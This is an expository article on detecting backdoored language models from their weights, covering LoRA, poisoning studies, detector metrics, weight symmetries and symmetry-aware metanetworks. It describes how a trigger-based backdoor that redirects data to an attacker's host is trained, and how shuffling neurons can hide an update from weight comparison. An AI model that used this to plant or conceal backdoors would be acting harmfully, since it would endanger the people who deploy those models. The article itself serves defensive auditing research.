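# Can networks that read raw weights audit language models for hidden behaviours?

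## What an audit of the weights has to decide

Weight-space auditing means examining a neural network's parameters, the numbers it acquired in training, to try to learn what the network does without running it. Most checks on a language model involve typing prompts and looking at the answers. The interest in parameters is about security, because companies and researchers download language models that strangers trained, and a stranger can train a model to misbehave in ways that ordinary use will not show.

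A *weight reader* is any program that judges a model from its parameters. The program can be a formula, a simple classifier or another language model. The model it inspects is the *target network*. Some weight readers are trained neural networks, called *metanetworks*. These are part of a wider line of research, which *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes as treating trained weights as data to learn from, like images or text.

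### The matrices in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. They read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and score every token in their vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) describes this process in its simplest form. An *embedding matrix*, a lookup table with one row per token, turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers transforms the vectors, and a final step converts the last vector into these scores.

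*OneComp* (Ichikawa, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design in which each layer holds seven large matrices. Four of them are used for attention, which moves information between positions in the text. If X holds one vector per token, the layer computes queries XW_q, keys XW_k and values XW_v. The dot product of one position's query with an earlier position's key measures how well the two match. A softmax turns these matches into proportions that sum to one. Each position receives an average of the values, weighted by those proportions, and the output matrix W_o writes the result back. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own slice of the matrices.

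The other three matrices form the MLP, which works on each position separately. The gate and up matrices each expand the vector to a greater width. The layer applies a nonlinear function to the gate output, then multiplies it entry by entry with the up output. The down matrix shrinks the product to the original width.

OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is an example of the sizes involved. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists its dimensions, and multiplying them gives the parameter counts.

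| Matrices in OLMo-2-7B | Size of each | Number | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key, value, output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 4 in each of 32 layers | 2.15 billion |
| Gate, up, down (MLP) | 4,096 × 11,008, or the reverse for down | 3 in each of 32 layers | 4.33 billion |
| Embedding and output head | 100,352 × 4,096 | 2 | 0.82 billion |

That makes 7.30 billion numbers in 226 matrices, or about 14.6 GB at the usual two bytes per number. Apart from the embedding and the output head, whose rows correspond to tokens, nothing in the file indicates what any row or column is for.

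### What fine-tuning changes

Most teams build such a model by taking a released base model and training it further on narrower data, which is called *fine-tuning*. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter, so the *update*, the difference between the new and old weights, contains as many numbers as the model itself.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a way to store an update in far fewer numbers. They freeze a weight matrix W of size d × k and train a *LoRA adapter*, which is a pair of thin matrices, B of size d × r and A of size r × k, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. For an input x, the layer then computes Wx + BAx, with a constant scaling factor on the second term. B starts at zero, so the adapter initially changes nothing. At rank 16, the adapter for one 4,096 × 4,096 attention matrix has 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, 128 times fewer than the 16.8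 million in the matrix itself. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on the query and value matrices only, and the file for each task shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB.

A small adapter can change weights throughout a model. The rank-16 adapters in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) change 196 matrices of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, seven in each of 28 layers. The publisher of an adapter can also merge it by computing W + BA and releasing the sum as an ordinary checkpoint (a complete file of weights). Only someone who has the original W can then subtract it to recover BA, up to rounding.

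### Backdoors and triggers

A *hidden behaviour* is one that training or editing put into a model and that ordinary use and testing do not reveal. It may be a general disposition, as in many models in the AuditBench collection, or depend on a condition. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a secret *trigger* is in the input.

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) built a backdoor that makes a good running example. The model is Gemma 3 270M, a small open model from Google, fine-tuned to write code for web requests. When a user asks for a Python function that posts a record to billing.northwind.test, the model writes it correctly. If the request also contains the sentence "This is for the Beech trial", the function it writes posts the record to billing.northwind.invalid instead. In a real attack, the attacker would own the second address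 and receive the record.

Bulut planted the rule using ordinary training data. A third of the 600 web tasks contained the trigger phrase and an answer with the wrong host. Another third contained a different project name and the right host, so Bulut could check that the rule responded only to its own phrase. With general coding examples mixed in, the poisoned share of the data ranged from 4% to 22%. Bulut counted a model as backdoored only if it followed the rule on at least 95% of held-out prompts with the trigger and at most 2% of those without it.

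An attacker can poison a model without controlling the whole training run. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays roughly constant as the model and its training data grow. Large models are therefore less protected against poisoning than their size suggests.

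Malicious code in a model's files and changes to the network's architecture are related threats that need other tools. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) separates poisoned weights from malicious code, for which malware scanners exist. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, sets aside altered architectures because a buyer can compare the network definition with the published design. That leaves the audit to look for poisoned weights in a model with a standard architecture and clean files.

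### Why testing can miss what the weights contain

A test exposes the Beech trial backdoor only if the prompt contains its trigger phrase or something close to it. With a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens, there are about 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers, and a tester who tried a million every second would take about 32 years to try them all. Sampling from the model without a prompt is not much better on its own. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a trial that drew 512 unprompted samples from a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one sample was related to Harry Potter, and it would not have set off the backdoor.

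Testing can do better than these figures for blind testing suggest. Microsoft found that a fragment of the trigger phrase, sometimes a single token, is often enough to activate a language model's backdoor. It also found that poisoned models tend to repeat pieces of their poisoning data when prompted with the special markers of their chat format. Its scanner uses both findings and needs no advance knowledge of the trigger, although it works best when the backdoor produces a fixed response.

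The argument for examining the weights is that they determine the model's next-token probabilities on every possible input, including those nobody has tried. Whatever turns .test into .invalid is in the file even when the model isn't running. But a program's source code also determines what the program does on every input, and competent reviewers often miss bugs in it. Bulut concludes that the argument gives reasons to try static analysis but doesn't prove that it works better than testing.

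### What the auditor holds, and what the reader answers

The difficulty of an audit depends a good deal on which files the auditor has. It is hardest when the auditor has only a checkpoint. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) studies this setting. Its reader, a fine-tuned language model, receives the raw weights of a small transformer and no base model to compare them with. Those weights mix together everything the network learned, and the backdoor is presumably a small part of it.

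An auditor who also has a trusted copy of the base model can subtract its weights from those of the audited model and examine only the update. Reese and colleagues report that this was "significantly easier" for TrojAI's weight-based detectors than judging networks trained from scratch, because they could search the difference for oddities. Bulut's auditor has both the base model and a brief, which states in a few sentences what the update is supposed to change.

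The third possibility is an adapter, where the update comes as a separate file. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) considers a public hub that has to screen thousands of adapters, any of which might have a backdoor, such as printing "HACKED" whenever the token "cf" appears. The hub has no training data, the trigger is unknown, and running every adapter on test prompts would be too slow.

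Weight readers also differ in what they return. The detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues returns a *flag*, poisoned or benign. Others return a *category*. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026), for example, sorts adapters by attributes of what they do, and also predicts how well they perform. The most ambitious answer is a *description in words*, such as "the update replaces .test with .invalid in the host". Even a language model used as a reader may not return a description. Kabra and colleagues trained one to pick short answers to fixed questions from a fixed vocabulary, and they combine these answers into a single anomaly score, which for an auditor amounts to a flag.

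The difference matters because the same change can be an attack or something the customer asked for. A company that is moving to a new internal domain may ask its supplier for exactly the redirect in Bulut's example. The language model that acted as reader flagged 40 of 47 updates with the redirect when Bulut's brief did not allow it, but only 1 when the brief did. An auditor who gets a flag without a description of the change cannot check it against the brief. It can also be hard to tell a planted backdoor from bad training when a network keeps misclassifying one kind of input, according to Reese and colleagues, who note that TrojAI's detectors raised many false alarms of this sort.

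### Measuring a detector

Most detectors produce a score, and the auditor flags every model that scores above some threshold. The *true positive rate* is the share of backdoored models that the detector flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of clean models that it flags. Bulut reports a true positive rate of 85% (40 of 47) and a false positive rate of 2.2% (7 of 320). Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

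AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, does not require choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. TrojAI at first used cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. The teams then spent much of their effort adjusting their probabilities, and the programme switched to AUROC to reward ranking instead.

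A detector can have a good AUROC and still be one that few people would want to use. Kabra and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.93 on one type of backdoor, but at the threshold where their reader catches 94% of the backdoored models, it also flags 20% of the clean ones. The rarer backdoors are, the larger the share of flagged models that are clean, and AUROC does not take rarity into account.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 models on a hub have a backdoor, and that a detector flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones. It would flag 9 backdoored models and about 50 clean ones, so only about 15% of its alarms would be correct. With the true and false positive rates of Kabra and colleagues, the same hub would get about 9 true alarms and 198 false ones. With Bulut's rates, it would get between 8 and 9 true alarms and about 22 false ones. The share of correct alarms is much higher in test collections,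 because they tend to have similar numbers of backdoored and clean models. About half of the 19,264 networks that TrojAI built had a backdoor, and in such a population 95% of the first detector's alarms would be correct.

The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for even half of the alarms on the imaginary hub to be real. Showing that a detector has a rate that low takes at least several hundred clean models. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report no false alarms, but they tested each detector on only 50 clean adapters, and zero out of 50 is compatible (at 95% confidence) with a true rate as high as 5.8%. Bulut used 320 clean updates for this reason, and aimed only to show that the rate was below 5%.

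### The case for weight reading, in six premises

The claim that weight readers can audit language models depends on six premises. The first three concern whether anyone can build such a reader, and the last three concern whether an auditor should rely on it.

1. The reader can see past arbitrary numbering. Reordering the neurons of a layer, with their connections, changes the file and leaves the network's function as it was. A reader that reacts to the order reacts to an accident.

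2. The models it trained on resemble the ones it will judge. Researchers usually make their own backdoored and clean examples. Even Bulut's method, which trains no classifier, compares each update with clean ones made by the same recipe, and a real supplier's recipe may be unknown.

3. The reader can take in a model of real size. The targets of Kabra and colleagues have about 2,000 parameters. OLMo-2-7B has some 3.6 million times as many.

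4. What it learned carries over to new attacks and new architectures. Reese and colleagues found that a technique that worked on image networks often failed on language networks until its developers had reworked it.

5. It tells the auditor something that running the model does not. Anyone who holds the weights can usually run them too, so the fair comparison is with a cheap behavioural test, and showing that the reader beats guessing is not enough.

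6. It still works when the attacker tries to hide. An *adaptive attacker* knows the detection method and trains the backdoor to evade it. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker who does not do this, and Bulut did not test one who does.

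## Different weights, same function

A checkpoint records both the function a network computes and choices that don't affect any output, such as the order of neurons within a layer. The first premise of weight reading is that a reader can ignore these choices, so it matters how many there are and what an auditor can do about them.

A *weight symmetry* is a change to the weights that leaves the network's function unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) defines a change g as a symmetry if f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for all weights θ and inputs x, where f(θ, x) is the network's output. Applying two symmetries in a row gives another symmetry, and every symmetry has an inverse, so a few simple kinds generate a very large family.

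### Reordering and rescaling neurons

An example network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, and computes W₂ ReLU(W₁x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of W₁ holds one hidden neuron's incoming weights, and each entry of W₂ is the weight on one neuron's output.

| | Original | Neurons swapped | Neuron 1 rescaled by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row of W₁ | (1, 2) | (3, −1) | (10, 20) |
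| Second row of W₁ | (3, −1) | (1, 2) | (3, −1) |
| W₂ | (4, 5) | (5, 4) | (0.4, 5) |
| Hidden values for x = (1, 1) | (3, 2) | (2, 3) | (30, 2) |
| Output for x = (1, 1) | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Output for x = (1, 4) | 36 | 36 | 36 |

Let P be the matrix that swaps two entries. Swapping the neurons replaces W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. ReLU acts on each entry separately, so ReLU(PW₁x) equals P ReLU(W₁x), and PᵀP is the identity. The network therefore computes the same function, although every position in the file now holds a different number. A program that compared the two files entry by entry would find a cosine similarity of only 0.75.

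A layer with n neurons has n! possible orders. The example has 2, but each MLP in OLMo-2-7B has 11,008 hidden neurons, and 11,008! has 39,713 digits. Each of the 32 layers has that many orders. In a gated MLP like OLMo's, the rows of the gate and up matrices have to move together. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, write the change as G → PG, U → PU and D → DPᵀ, where P is the permutation matrix and D is the down matrix. They also permute the entries of the vectors that pass between layers, which requires the same reordering throughout the model.

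The last column of the table shows rescaling. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z), so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c does not change the network's output. This gives infinitely many equivalent settings of the weights. Other nonlinear functions allow other changes. With tanh, flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the output the same. The gate in most language models uses a function that does not scale like ReLU, but the up output enters the product directly, so multiplying a row of the up matrix by c and dividing the matching column of the down matrix by c still cancels.

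### The freedom inside attention

Attention allows much larger changes. If x and y are the column vectors of two tokens, the score between them in one head is the dot product of a query and a key, (W_Q x)ᵀ(W_K y) = xᵀW_QᵀW_K y. For any invertible matrix M, this score stays the same if W_Q is replaced with MW_Q and W_K with M⁻ᵀW_K, where M⁻ᵀ is the inverse of M's transpose. The score becomes xᵀW_QᵀMᵀM⁻ᵀW_K y, and the two middle matrices cancel. In a head whose queries have 128 entries, M contains 16,384 numbers, and almost any choice of them makes M invertible.

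The value and output matrices can be changed together in a similar way. Attention averages the values, so multiplying every value by an invertible matrix N multiplies the average by N. Replacing W_V with NW_V and W_O with W_O N⁻¹ therefore leaves the result unchanged. The order of the heads doesn't matter either, because the layer adds their contributions, provided each head keeps its own slices of the four matrices.

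These are the only symmetries of a plain attention layer, except at special weights, such as when two heads have the same query-key product. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) states this as a theorem from earlier work. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) identifies the products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V as the quantities within a head that do not depend on the choice of M and N.

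Two features of recent language models reduce this freedom. The first is rotary position encoding, which rotates each pair of entries in a query or key by an angle that depends on the token's position. This puts a rotation between W_Qᵀ and W_K, so M cancels only if it commutes with that rotation for every distance between tokens. Tran and colleagues prove that M can then only rotate and scale each pair of entries. In a head of width 128, that leaves 128 free numbers instead of 16,384. Rotary encoding doesn't affect the value-output freedom or the freedom to reorder the heads.

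The other feature is grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head to save memory. Any change to the shared key has to cancel in every query head of the group, so the whole group must use the same M. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) proves for rotations that the number of independent choices falls from one per head to one per group, and *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) finds the same for rescaling. Reordering is also more limited, because heads can swap only within a group or along with their whole group. With 32 query heads in 8 groups, the number of allowed orders falls from about 2.6 × 10³⁵ to about 4.4 × 10¹⁵.

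A reader must account for exactly the symmetries its target has. If it misses some, it treats functionally identical models as different. If it assumes too many, it cannot tell apart models that behave differently, which is worse for an audit. Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026), in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, treat the query-key entries within a head as interchangeable. This is right for the vision transformers they study but would be wrong for a model with rotary encoding. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals*, go further in one version of their reader. To save parameters, it treats the network's inputs as interchangeable with one another, and its outputs likewise, and they add position labels to tell them apart. A language model's outputs are tokens, so without such labels a reader could not distinguish a model that writes .test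 from one that writes .invalid.

### Four ways to handle symmetry

A reader F is *invariant* if applying a symmetry g to the weights θ leaves its output unchanged, so that F(g·θ) = F(θ). It is *equivariant* if its output changes in the matching way, so that F(g·θ) = g·F(θ). A reader that flags whole models should be invariant. A reader that gives each neuron a suspicion score should be equivariant, because swapping two neurons should swap their scores. Zhou and colleagues use both properties in one reader. They stack equivariant layers, which makes the whole stack equivariant, and end with an invariant step that turns the stack's output into a single answer.

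One remedy is to build the symmetry into the network that reads the weights. This guarantees the same output for any two sets of weights related by that symmetry, but the designer has to work out the symmetries of each new architecture. Another remedy is to convert the weights to a standard form, for instance by sorting the neurons or aligning them with a template, so that any ordinary classifier can read them. But a standard form can be unstable, since two neurons with almost equal sorting values may swap places after a tiny change to the weights.

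The third remedy is to train an ordinary reader on randomly transformed copies of each network. Zhou and colleagues use this method as a comparison. It needs no special architecture, but the reader learns the symmetry only approximately, from a tiny sample of the possible neuron orders.

The simplest remedy is to use only symmetric statistics, such as the mean and quantiles of each layer's weights. A predictor based only on these is the layer statistics baseline, often called StatNN. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues describe it as an extreme case of their method, in which the reader summarises each layer before processing any connections between neurons. These statistics do not depend on the order of the neurons, but they can depend on other arbitrary choices, such as a neuron's scale. In the small network above, rescaling one neuron by 10 raises the mean of W₁ from 1.25 to 8.

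Zhou and colleagues compared how well their equivariant reader and StatNN predicted the test accuracy of thousands of small image classifiers. They measured how closely the predicted and true rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the equivariant reader scored 0.934 and StatNN 0.915. On classifiers trained on house-number images, the gap was wider, 0.931 against 0.843. Both readers ignore neuron order, so the gap reflects information lost in StatNN's statistics and doesn't show how much either reader gains from ignoring the order.

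### When the auditor knows the base model

An auditor may not need these remedies if the models under inspection were all fine-tuned from the same base. Ordinary gradient training adjusts each neuron's weights without reordering the neurons, so neuron 57 of the fine-tuned model is still a version of neuron 57 of the base.

Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, tested how much a common start helps. They trained 1,000 image classifiers, each on 25 of 50 classes, and tested how well a reader could identify those 25. Half of the classifiers started from their own random weights, and the other half started from one shared network that had trained for a single pass through a set of other classes. A linear reader, which is sensitive to the order of neurons, scored 0.844 on the classifiers with the shared start and 0.502 on the others, which is about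 chance. The experiment does not show that neuron order alone caused the failure, because networks with different random starts also differ in other ways. Horwitz and colleagues doubt that permutations explain all the irrelevant variation between models.

Many models share a base model. Horwitz and colleagues examined about 250,000 models on the Hugging Face hub whose pre-training was documented, and found that half of them belonged to 20 families, each descended from a common ancestor.

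Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Reference Matters*, write each fine-tuned matrix as the base matrix plus an update, so the base cancels in the difference between two fine-tunes. Each model in their test had been trained on 50 of 100 image classes, and a reader had to predict which ones. Subtracting the base raised accuracy from 91.1% to 96.8% on one architecture but left it at 77.9% on another. An auditor without the base can start from the average of many of its fine-tunes instead. Shin and colleagues did this, let training adjust the average, and reached 97.3% on the first architecture.

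StatNN did badly on the same task, scoring 65.8% on the first architecture and between 50.5% and 52.4% on the other three, where guessing would score 50%. A likely reason is that its statistics ignore neuron order. When models share a base, that order lets a reader compare the same neuron across them.

For language models, the best evidence that fine-tuning preserves neuron order comes from Zhu and colleagues, who tested whether one model descends from another. They compared 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. In each layer, they paired the rows of one model's up matrix with the most similar rows of the other's, then checked whether the paired rows came in the same order in both files. In all 69 pairs of related models, the orders agreed far more than they would by chance. One of the models, Llemma, had trained on a further 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, equal to 37.5% of the tokens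 used to train Llama 2 itself. The test doesn't measure what share of neurons kept their exact place, but it leaves little doubt that the order survives normal fine-tuning.

### When the supplier reorders the neurons

All of this assumes that the supplier has not reordered the model's hidden units. Zhu and colleagues point out that their test can fail if someone fine-tunes a model and then shuffles these units. Shuffling requires no data or training and leaves any backdoor working exactly as before. It also prevents an auditor from isolating the update by subtracting the base weights. If the supplier releases P(W + Δ), where W is the base matrix, Δ the update and P the shuffle, subtracting W leaves mostly the difference between the shuffled and original base weights, which obscures the update.

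Research on model provenance, which tries to catch developers who pass off a copied model as their own, shows how large the effect can be. *REEF* (2024) permuted the weights of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B, and similarity measures that compare weights directly fell almost to zero. In *SELF* (2025), a permutation greatly changed a model's query and key matrices but moved its output scores by only 8.21 × 10⁻⁵. *SELF* also used the attention symmetry as an attack by applying a random matrix to each head of OPT-1.3B, an older model without rotary encoding. These experiments tested whether a program could recognise a copied model, so it is still an open question how much reordering would lower a backdoor detector's accuracy.

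An auditor who has the base can undo much of this. Matching each row of the shuffled matrix to the most similar row of the base reveals the permutation. Cosine similarity works for this even if the rows have been rescaled, because multiplying a whole row by a positive factor does not change it. If the supplier has also shuffled the entries of the vectors that pass between layers, the auditor can start with the embedding matrix, whose rows still correspond to known tokens. Zhu and colleagues built a more robust test that aligns hidden units by their activations, the values they take on sample inputs. It still recognised Vicuna, a fine-tune of Llama 2, after they retrained any one of its 32 MLPs from scratch. However, this test requires running the model, so it does not rely on the weights alone.

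A model's weights can be reordered or rotated for harmless reasons. *GaugeQuant* (2026), for example, learns rotations of the value and output matrices that make a model easier to compress. An auditor who finds such a change should undo it and continue the audit.

So when the base model is known, an auditor can deal with reordered weights by aligning the checkpoint to the base, and has less need for a symmetry-aware reader. The case for symmetry-aware readers is stronger when the auditor has only one checkpoint and nothing to align it with.

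### Adapters stay ambiguous

A LoRA adapter can store the same update as many different pairs of factors, which is a problem even when the base is known and the supplier is honest. For any invertible r × r matrix R, the pair (BR, R⁻¹A) gives the same update as (B, A), because RR⁻¹ cancels in the product. At rank 16, R has 256 free numbers for each matrix the adapter changes. Because ordinary training starts A from random values, two runs can reach much the same update but store it in very different factors.

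Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning on LoRAs* that adapters generally lack the usual neuron permutations, because the rows of B and the columns of A have to line up with the frozen base. They trained 2,000 adapters for Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, each on a random selection from 19 sources of science questions, and used them to test several ways of handling R. The readers had to predict the adapted model's score on a question-answering test and identify the sources. In a third task, the readers had to identify which of ten image classes each adapter for an image generator had been trained on.

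| What the reader receives | Test score (R²; 1 is perfect) | Data sources (accuracy) | Image classes (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw B and A | 0.107 | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| B and A, rotated to match a template | 0.965 | 55.0% | 87.8% |
| Singular values of BA | 0.983 | 55.1% | 65.6% |
| The full product BA | 0.981 | 62.5% | 88.9% |
| B and A, through equivariant layers | 0.987 | 60.5% | 90.4% |

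The reader that received raw factors failed at all three tasks. Any of the remedies was enough to predict the test score, including the singular values, which measure the size of an update along its main directions. But the singular values did much worse at identifying image classes. Putterman and colleagues explain that reversing the sign of B leaves every singular value unchanged but can completely change what the model does. An auditor who wants to know what an adapter does, and not just how well it performs, needs a representation of the update that keeps the directions.

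The product BA is the simplest such form and removes the ambiguity completely, but it is much larger than the adapter itself. In a trial with adapters for models of up to 175 billion parameters, the network that read the full products ran out of memory on the largest.

A reader can handle the symmetry and still be of little use. The best result on the data sources was only 62.5%, compared with about 50% for guessing. In *W2T*, Han and colleagues trained adapters for Llama-3.2-3B on text labelled with emotions and tested whether readers could identify the emotions. Putterman and colleagues' equivariant reader had an AUROC of 0.48, no better than readers of the raw factors. *W2T*'s reader, which first converts each adapter to a standard form, reached 0.61.

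## How symmetry-aware readers are built

Most symmetry-aware readers build on two designs from 2023. The *equivariant weight layer* turns a network's weight matrices into new matrices of the same shapes, combining entries only in ways that don't depend on the order of the neurons. The *graph metanetwork* represents the network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights on the edges, and processes it with a graph neural network. Researchers first used both designs on small image networks and later had to rework them for transformers.

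### Why neuron order forces a layer to reuse coefficients

Navon, Shamsian and colleagues derived the weight layer in *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023), as did Zhou and colleagues. They start from an unrestricted linear layer, which reads every weight of the target network and computes a new number for each position. This layer needs one coefficient for every pair of positions. A target with two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices has 2 million weights, so the layer would need 4 trillion coefficients.

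Equivariance removes nearly all of them. Let θ(α, β) be the coefficient with which the weight at position β contributes to the output at position α. A reordering σ moves the weight at β to σ(β), and equivariance requires the output at α to move to σ(α). This works for every possible target only if

θ(σ(α), σ(β)) = θ(α, β) for every reordering σ.

Two coefficients must therefore be equal whenever some reordering maps one coefficient's pair of positions to the other's. All the pairs connected in this way form an *orbit*, and the layer has one free coefficient per orbit.

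We can count the orbits by starting with the weight in row j and column k of one matrix, which connects neuron k of one layer to neuron j of the next. Any other weight in the same matrix shares its row, its column or neither. Reordering the neurons can turn a row-sharing pair into any other row-sharing pair, but never into a column-sharing pair. These three cases, plus the weight paired with itself, give four coefficients per matrix. A weight in the next matrix either leaves neuron j or does not, and a weight in the previous matrix either enters neuron k or does not, so each of these matrices adds two coefficients. A matrix further away has no layer of neurons in common with the first, so one coefficient covers all of it.

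The target with two large matrices now needs 4 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 12 coefficients instead of 4 trillion. The number would be the same even if the layers were ten times as wide.

### One weight layer, written out

All the weights in an orbit have the same coefficient, so the layer only needs their sum or mean. "Every weight outside this row" is also just the matrix total minus the row total. After this regrouping, the layer of Zhou and colleagues computes

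new W_jk = d·W_jk + c·(mean of row j) + b·(mean of column k) + c′·(mean of column j in the next matrix) + b′·(mean of row k in the previous matrix) + Σ_s a_s·(mean of matrix s),

with similar terms for biases. The letters a to d are learned, and each matrix has its own set. Zhou and colleagues prove that nothing is missing: if all the neurons in each layer are interchangeable, every linear equivariant map has this form for some choice of coefficients.

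The small network from the previous section has W₁ = [(1, 2), (3, −1)] and W₂ = (4, 5). For the weight from input 1 to hidden neuron 1, the layer combines six values: the weight itself (1), its row mean (1.5), its column mean (2), the mean of W₁ (1.25), the mean of neuron 1's outgoing weights (4) and the mean of W₂ (4.5). If every coefficient is 1, the result is 14.25. Swapping the two hidden neurons moves the weight to the second row but leaves all six values unchanged, so 14.25 appears in the second row of the output.

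A single number per weight can hold few intermediate results, so in practice each weight has a vector of numbers, called channels, and each coefficient becomes a small matrix that mixes them. The nonlinear function between layers acts on each entry separately, so it preserves equivariance.

Navon and colleagues also use the orbit argument to derive the reader's final, invariant step. A linear function multiplies the weights by a coefficient vector w and sums the results. It is invariant only if w = ρ(g)w for every reordering g, where ρ(g) is the matrix that carries out the reordering. The coefficients must then be equal within each orbit, so the function can only use sums over orbits. Zhou and colleagues average each weight matrix and each bias vector, which turns a network of L layers into 2L numbers per channel, and pass these to an ordinary neural network. On raw weights, this averaging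 would be a crude baseline built on layer statistics. It can capture more here because the reader's earlier layers have already combined each weight with information about its neighbours.

The layer written out above is the parameter-saving version from the previous section, which also allows the inputs and outputs to be reordered. A stricter version allows only hidden neurons to be reordered, and Zhou and colleagues note that it is mathematically equivalent to the layer of Navon and colleagues. But its number of coefficients grows with the square of the number of inputs and outputs. For OLMo-2-7B, which has a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens, the final matrix alone would need about 20 billion coefficients per pair of channels, nearly three times the number of parameters in the model.

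Zhou and colleagues compared the strict version with the smaller one, including its position labels, on small networks that each store one picture by mapping pixel coordinates to colours. The readers had to name the object in the picture from the weights. On CIFAR-10 pictures, the smaller version scored 46.6% with 35% as many parameters as the strict version, which scored 44.1%. The smaller version did worse at predicting the accuracy of house-number classifiers, where its rank agreement with the true values was 0.856, against 0.931 for the strict version.

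### Attention layers and other architectures

The weight layer gives every entry of a row the same influence on the row mean. *Neural Functional Transformers*, a second 2023 paper by Zhou's group, uses attention instead, so the reader can learn how much each weight should influence the others. Attention over an unordered set does not depend on the order of its members, so the layer can stay equivariant.

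*Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures* (Lim, Maron and colleagues, 2023) compares readers on a task where they edit the weights of a network that stores a handwritten digit to make the digit thicker. The error was 0.069 for the symmetric reader with plain weight layers, 0.051 for the version with attention, and 0.306 for an ordinary neural network that received the raw weights. On a second task, raising the contrast of colour pictures, the two symmetric readers had almost equal errors of 0.0203 and 0.0200.

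A larger problem was that each new architecture needed its own derivation. In *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024), Zhou, Finn and Harrison generalised the method so that a program can do the derivation. The orbit argument requires only a list of which rows and columns of which matrices must move together. From that list, the program works out the possible relations between any two weights and creates one coefficient for each. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues credit this work with the most expressive equivariant layers for recurrent networks and transformers, but the method covers only reorderings.

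Attention also has the much larger freedom described in the previous section, since an invertible matrix M can change a head's queries and keys without changing its output. In 2025, Viet-Hoang Tran, Thieu Vo and colleagues introduced Transformer-NFN, whose layers are equivariant to the full symmetry group of plain multi-head attention. They released it with a collection of small vision transformers, each with about 20,000 parameters, trained on handwritten digits.

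Kalogeropoulos and colleagues used this collection to compare how well several readers ranked the transformers by accuracy. Transformer-NFN scored 0.906, the layer statistics baseline 0.879, and a graph metanetwork that handles only reorderings 0.916. Covering more symmetries therefore brought no visible advantage, although these readers differ in other ways. Transformer-NFN also needs a lot of compute, because the amount grows with the cube of the target's embedding width. It would be wrong for a language model with rotary position encoding, because it assumes more freedom in M than such a model has.

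### Drawing a network as a graph

Lim and colleagues wanted to avoid deriving symmetries by hand. The early weight layers could not process normalisation layers or attention, and a reader built for one architecture could not process a network with a different number of layers. A graph neural network accepts graphs of any shape and ignores the order of their nodes. The designer then has to draw a graph in which exactly the right nodes are interchangeable. Zhang, Kofinas and colleagues developed the same idea at the same time, in a 2023 workshop paper and a fuller 2024 paper.

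The obvious choice is the *computation graph*, which has a node for every value the network computes. It becomes wasteful when a network uses the same weight many times, because each use needs its own edge. In an example from Lim and colleagues, a 2 × 2 filter slides over a 4 × 4 image in steps of two. The filter has 4 weights, but the graph needs 16 edges, and a larger image would need more. A transformer has the same problem because it applies the same matrices at every position in the text.

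Their solution is the *parameter graph*, in which each parameter appears on only one edge. A program goes through the network from input to output, builds a small graph for each layer and joins it to the previous layer's graph. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues changed several of the rules for building these graphs in 2026.

| Part of the network | Lim and colleagues | Kalogeropoulos and colleagues |
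|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | One node per neuron and one edge per weight. An extra node holds the biases, with an edge to each neuron | The same nodes and edges, but each bias is a feature of its neuron's node |
| Convolution | One node per channel, and a separate edge for each position in the filter | One node per channel, and a single edge that carries the whole filter |
| Normalisation | Two extra nodes for the learned parameters, each with edges to the neurons | A new node for each neuron, holding the shift. The edge from the old node carries the scale |
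| Residual connection | Edges without parameters, with a fixed weight of 1 | Edges without parameters, one for each channel |

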